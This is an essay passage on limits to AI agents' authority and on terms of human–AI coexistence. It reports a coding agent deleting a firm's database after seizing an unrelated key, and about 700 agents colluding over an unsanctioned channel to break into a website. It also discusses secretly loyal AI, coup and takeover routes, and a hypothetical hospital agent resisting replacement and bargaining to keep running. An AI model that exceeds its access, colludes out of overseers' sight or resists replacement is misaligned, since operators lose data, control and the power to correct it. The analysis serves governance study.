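Heitzig and Potham's measure could provide one such limit. In an appendix, they suggest letting an agent serve its principal but forbidding any action that it expects to reduce humanity's total power in the long run. This rule could stop a landlord from using agents to take away tenants' choices, if the formula gave the tenants enough weight. But the agent would have to decide which orders broke the rule, and someone would still need to be able to correct its mistakes.

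## Limits on delegated authority and terms of coexistence

People can't correct an agent's mistake if the agent has destroyed what they would need to fix it. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car-rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a key that would let it do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Thirty hours later, the company's founder was still restoring service.

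An agent's delegated authority is the set of decisions and actions its principal has permitted. Nobody at PocketOS meant to let the agent erase the company's records, but the key gave it the ability to. In practice, an agent can do whatever its keys allow unless something outside the agent stops it.

### Permissions, reversals and stop buttons

Narrow permissions would have been the simplest protection. If the key had worked only in the test environment, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent decided. But somebody has to predict what access each task needs, and the agent gets stuck whenever they grant too little. Permissions can also miss indirect routes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a model with no access to a system can still affect it if people or other programs act on its output.

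Reversible actions limit the damage when permissions turn out to be too wide. A storage company could hold deleted data for a week before erasing it, and its customers could keep backups where no agent can reach them. This takes extra storage and is a little less convenient. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

Being able to stop an agent mid-task helps most when the task has many small steps. It would have done little for PocketOS, because a single command can finish before anyone reacts. Stopping halfway can also do harm, for example when an agent has moved half of a firm's records to a new system. Engineers can avoid this by dividing the work into steps that each leave the system usable, but the work then takes longer.

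Named responsibility means that a particular person answers for what the agent does. The PocketOS incident involved PocketOS, the coding tool Cursor, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and the storage provider Railway. With so many firms involved, each can easily assume that another will catch a mistake. Someone who has to answer for an agent has a reason to check its keys beforehand, but also a reason to forbid anything unusual, even when it would be useful.

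### Decisions that need a person

Some decisions may be too important to leave to an agent at all. Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in democratic governance, military uses of AI and critical infrastructure.

If the earlier committee of two people and three AIs that vote alike set such a minimum, requiring at least one person's vote to pass any motion, the AIs could no longer act alone. But the two people still couldn't pass anything the AIs opposed, because they have only two of the five votes. The people would gain a joint veto and the AIs would keep theirs, so a minimum meant to keep people in charge would have to be higher.

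The main drawback of requiring human approval is delay. Someone who needs five minutes to judge a request can handle at most 12 an hour, while a fault in a power grid can spread in seconds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends stronger authorisation for actions with graver consequences, but also recommends that designers count the harm that delay could do. When seconds matter, people can approve a rule in advance, such as disconnecting any line that overheats, and let software apply it. They then control the rule but not how it is applied in each case, which is fine as long as they foresaw the cases that arise.

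Adding more checks helps only if the checks fail in different cases. If three reviewers each independently miss a tenth of dangerous requests, all three will miss about one in a thousand. If the reviewers are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, they will still miss one in ten, the same as a single reviewer.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making after handing it to AI. A hospital, for example, might schedule operations without its agents for one day each year. The drill would slow work that day and require some overtime. The hospital would also have to keep employing people who know how the schedule works, because a legal right to take back control would be hard to use without them.

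Developers can also set limits through training. In September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, Microsoft AI's draft rules for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code will guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

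A model that followed this code would presumably have reported PocketOS's login problem and stopped. Its users would end up with more unfinished work, especially on jobs they run overnight. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how reliably a model would fail at a task rather than take a forbidden shortcut. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code covers the models Microsoft makes but not the ones it hosts, so a business that buys its AI through Microsoft may get a model the code doesn't cover.

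### Banning full autonomy or large swarms

Two other proposals would forbid certain kinds of AI system. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which path the program takes |
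| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writing new code and running it |

They conclude from a review of products and earlier research that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, so they would stop short of the fifth level. They accept that higher levels can be more helpful, and give the example of an agent that helps a blind person find their way on busy staircases, which would be much less useful if it had to ask permission at every step.

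How many useful agents the ban would prohibit depends on what "fully autonomous" means. In the paper's main definition, these agents can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent in a well-made sandbox could remain legal. The description of the fifth level omits those words and would cover most of today's coding agents, which are among the most useful agents. The narrower ban is easier to defend, though somebody would have to decide which constraints are tight enough. The danger also depends on what an agent can access. A multi-step agent with access to a company's bank account can do more harm than a fully autonomous one that can't reach anything outside its sandbox.

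*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) proposes outlawing large swarms of agents. Davenport thinks agents need a human in the loop, and that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which supports the second claim. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 7,500 hours to read them all, or nearly four years of full-time work.

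But the ban would also rule out valuable work, since the same project produced one of the most important mathematical results of the year. A computer could check the proof, so people could trust it without reading the messages. Watching every step matters much more when agents can affect the outside world as they work.

Davenport's other main example is the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a test. They found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then broke into the site. A ban on swarms would have missed this case if it counted only agents whose operator meant them to work together. A firm could also evade the ban by dividing a thousand agents into groups of nine. A limit on how many agents can reach the internet, or reach one another, would be harder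 to enforce than a headcount, but it would allow projects like the proof.

### Agents that deal with other people's agents

Most of these limits assume that one organisation can impose them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, also covers cases where none can, and distinguishes three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share a platform and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole.

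The remedy for the two assistants that booked every restaurant in town would depend on the setting. A company that ran both could tell them to stop. A booking platform could charge a cancellation fee if its members agreed. If the assistants booked through each restaurant's own website, no single body could change their incentives. The framework from Reid and colleagues identifies who can act on each risk, and which risks fall to nobody, more than it sets new limits.

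An organisation can protect itself in open environments by restricting its agent to a few fixed tasks. For example, a purchasing agent might deal only with suppliers the firm has already approved. But the firm then loses much of the benefit of an agent that could search the whole market, and a rival that takes the risk may get better prices.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest partly separating the markets where agents trade from the rest of the economy. They fear something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Agents might trade in their own currency, which people could convert into ordinary money only under supervision. If prices among the agents collapsed, conversion could be halted before the losses spread.

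Such a market could also settle some conflicts between users. Suppose two people's assistants are both trying to book the last room at a hotel. One assistant could give up the room in return for some of the agents' currency, then spend it on something its user cares about more. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that more capable assistants tend to negotiate better deals. They also warn that constant negotiation could widen the gap between people who have good assistants and people who don't, and separating the markets wouldn't fix that.

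Separation also slows transactions, since every exchange of currency adds a delay, and a completely sealed market would be useless because its agents couldn't buy anything people want. Achieving separation is the harder problem, because it depends on everyone who trades in the market. One firm that accepts the delays can't protect the wider economy by itself. Tomašev and colleagues expect an open agent economy to emerge by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it.

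Baronchelli finds that warning persuasive and expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli proposes judging any such arrangement by whether someone harmed by a result that many agents produced can reach a person with the authority to correct it.

### When obedience is the danger

A general who is planning a coup would welcome many of these limits. An agent that has precise permissions, stops on command and answers to one named officer is a dependable weapon for that officer. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, describe three routes to such a coup:

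1. **Singular loyalty.** Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
2. **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has systems built that appear to serve the law but covertly serve the head of the company. Those systems could then pass on the same loyalty to the next generation they help to build.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people get superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion or hacking while everyone else goes without.

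Singular loyalty doesn't require deception or a fault in the AI. It could also weaken resistance after a coup, since strikes lose their force if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Davidson and colleagues are describing AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. Singular loyalty is most dangerous if armies also replace soldiers with such systems. They expect armies to be cautious, but think competition between countries could rush them.

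The proposed remedies divide control among more people. AI companies would enforce rules against misuse, let auditors look for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier couldn't give someone control of the whole state. But using several suppliers costs more than using one, and their systems may work together badly in an emergency. Wider access to powerful AI also gives more people the chance to misuse or steal it. Audits could miss a secret loyalty, because a system built to hide it may behave perfectly until it has real weapons.

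### What Claude and ChatGPT should refuse

Developers can also train models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. Anthropic argues there that such seizures have historically needed the cooperation of many people, and that Claude should see itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether people gain power through a fair process, remain accountable, and act openly. Helping with the most extreme and flagrant attempts is one of the few things the constitution forbids absolutely.

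The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, says that humanity should stay in control of how AI is used and shaped. It rules out using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance, undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic life. These commitments would cover many of the steps towards a coup.

Rules like these are easiest to apply to blatant requests, such as one to plan the arrest of a parliament. A request to draft an emergency decree is harder to judge, because governments face real emergencies and a model that refused every such request would obstruct legitimate ones. A plotter could also divide the work among thousands of copies of a model, so that one wrote a payroll program, another planned fuel deliveries, and none had enough information to object.

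Whoever controls a model can retrain it after it refuses an order, whereas a soldier who refuses may still refuse the next day. A model's refusal therefore protects people only if someone else can check how its developer trains it, so Davidson and colleagues' audits matter even for models with good published rules.

Claude's constitution distinguishes refusing to help from resisting control. Claude can act as a conscientious objector by declining a task and explaining why, but it should not use deception, sabotage or escape to prevent people from shutting it down or retraining it. This distinction makes sense because an agent that fought its operators whenever it suspected a coup could do enormous harm if it was wrong. The distinction leaves open what should happen when the agent objects to its own replacement.

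### The right to replace an agent

Suppose an agent has scheduled a hospital's operations for five years. The hospital decides to replace it with a newer model. The agent objects that its successor will make more mistakes, and says it would prefer to keep working. It is capable enough that the hospital can't be sure of winning if the agent resists.

Coexistence, in the broad sense, is a lasting arrangement in which people and capable AI systems share a society without either dominating the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes an arrangement in which AI has to stay open to correction, restriction and replacement. The paper doesn't require anyone to treat AI systems as persons or to assume that they have interests of their own. On this account, the hospital should consider the warning about mistakes because patients could suffer if it is true, but the agent's preference for staying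 gives it no claim on the job.

The hospital might still be unable to carry out its decision. If nobody else understands the schedule, the agent is effectively irreplaceable, whatever its contract says. The paper therefore recommends that institutions retain expertise, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives. It also suggests testing whether supervisors can still intervene in practice as agents gain autonomy. The hospital's annual drill would be one such test.

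The paper sketches a measure of how stable cooperation is, based on institutions, people's incentives, the distribution of authority, and how compatible AI behaviour is with human interests. It leaves the formula undefined and acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate a score. This is a reasonable start, but separate measures of oversight and recovery would probably be more useful than a single score.

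More seriously, this account sets out what people need to keep but gives a capable agent no reason to let them keep it. It depends on the agent being corrigible, or on people being strong enough to win a conflict with it. It also does not answer the earlier question of whether people could wrong an agent by having the power to stop it at will.

### Governed mutual benefit

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, thinks coexistence will last only if both sides benefit. AI gives people information, predictions and labour, while people and their institutions give AI data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate. Chakraborty takes the idea from ecology, where partnerships between species can turn into exploitation when conditions change, and adds governance to keep the exchange fair. The model describes a whole society with one equation:

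rate of change of *x* = *b* − *Ax* − *νx*³

Here *x* is a list of numbers describing how everyone is doing. Each person and each AI system has a score for physical security, for trust and for social legitimacy, and each AI also has one for its development. The term *b* is support from outside, and *νx*³ is a brake that becomes much stronger as a score grows. The matrix *A* contains everything else:

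*A* = *Q* + *γG* + *λK* − *δM*

*Q* stands for each score's tendency to settle down by itself, *G* for governance, *K* for conflict and *M* for mutual benefit. The Greek letters are the weights on these terms. Chakraborty proves that if the first three terms outweigh mutual benefit, in a precise sense, society settles into the same stable state from any starting point.

A version of the model with a single score shows that stability is not the same as a good outcome. Let *b* and *ν* both be 1. If *A* is 1, the score settles at about 0.68. If stronger governance raises *A* to 3, the score recovers faster after a disturbance but settles at only about 0.32, so society is more stable but worse off. If mutual benefit instead outweighs the other terms, so that *A* is −1, and there is no outside support, the score can settle at either 1 or −1, depending on where it starts. Mutual benefit can therefore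 raise the score while weakening the guarantee of a single outcome. Adding conflict makes a single outcome easier to guarantee, because *K* enters the formula with the same sign as governance.

Some of the model's assumptions are hard to accept. In its equation, every score moves in whatever direction raises one shared measure of coexistence, so people and AI systems always pursue the same goal. In the restaurant example, each assistant pursued its own goal, and both users ended up worse off. The model leaves out this kind of conflict, which is the main reason to worry about coexistence. The proof that a resting point always exists also has a gap, because it needs the cubic brake to act on every score, but the model introduces that brake only for AI development.

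Chakraborty also ran simulations of a simpler version, which tracks human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict.

| | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0 | 0.060 | 23.2 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 | 41.4 |
| Excessive governance | 0.352 | 0 | 0.207 | 67.8 |

Moderate governance scored by far the best, partly because of how the coexistence index works. The index is high only when AI development, human wellbeing and governance are all high, so a society that chose slower AI development would score badly even if its people were thriving. Someone who doesn't count AI development as good in itself could view the last row more favorably, since it shows no domination.

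Across 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state with little benefit for anyone. The initial level of AI development mostly determined which outcome followed. The theorem about a single stable state therefore can't apply to the simulated society, which has at least three. The simulations are best read as Chakraborty presents them, as stress tests of a simplified model rather than measurements of real societies.

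At the hospital, Chakraborty would let people decide when to interrupt, correct or redesign a system. Chakraborty also favours actions that people can undo, so the hospital might keep the old agent in storage and run both systems side by side for a month. This would address the agent's warning about mistakes, but the hospital would have to pay for two systems. The bargain between people and AI benefits AI systems in general, but an agent about to be replaced gets nothing from the data and energy that go to its successor, so mutual benefit gives it little reason not to resist.

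### Legal rights as a reason to cooperate

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein try to supply that reason in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider powerful AI systems whose goals differ from people's. If people can switch off or retrain these systems at will, the systems have a reason to strike first. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to strike even earlier. Both sides face the same kind of dilemma as the diners' assistants, with much more at stake.

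Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, and the prospect of future trades would make peace better for both than conflict. The argument is based on incentives, so it doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

The payoffs from the restaurant example illustrate the change. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a successful first strike 4, being struck 1, and open conflict 2. Each side then does better by striking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 2 to the value of peace, peace is worth 5 and a first strike still only 4, so neither side wants to attack a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting (2) than by holding back (1). Rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because each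 side still has to trust the other to choose it.

The argument is weakest when one side is far stronger. If a first strike would bring an AI system 10 because it could take everything people own, trade worth 2 won't deter it. Trade can benefit both parties even when one is better at everything, but the stronger party may still gain more by taking the other's land and energy. Rights might make a violent takeover less likely while speeding up a gradual one, which is a new form of Kulveit and colleagues' worry. AI systems with property could grow rich, outbid people for necessities and pay for political influence, all without breaking a contract.

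Suleyman (2026), who heads Microsoft AI, objects to AI rights altogether in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*. Suleyman asserts that AI systems aren't conscious, and argues that a system trained to think it might have rights could become impossible to control. The main target is Anthropic, a competitor, which says in Claude's constitution that it isn't sure whether Claude's interests matter morally. Salib and Goldstein's argument doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious, since companies have rights without being conscious. The concern about control is a serious objection to it, because an agent that can own property and sue has more ways to resist its owner. But their argument is about systems that people might fail to control anyway, and having something to lose could help restrain those systems.

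With a contract, the hospital's agent could take its objection to court instead of sabotaging the schedule. The contract might entitle it to a month's notice and a payment but, like an employee's contract, wouldn't necessarily entitle it to stay. The payment could be worth having even for an agent about to be switched off, if the agent cares about something beyond its own survival. An agent that wanted patients to recover, for example, could leave the money to a clinic. An agent that wanted only to keep running would need a different term, such as a promise that the hospital would keep a copy of it running elsewhere. The hospital might prefer that promise to a fight, but it would then have to keep running a system it had decided to replace, and the next agent would know that objecting works.
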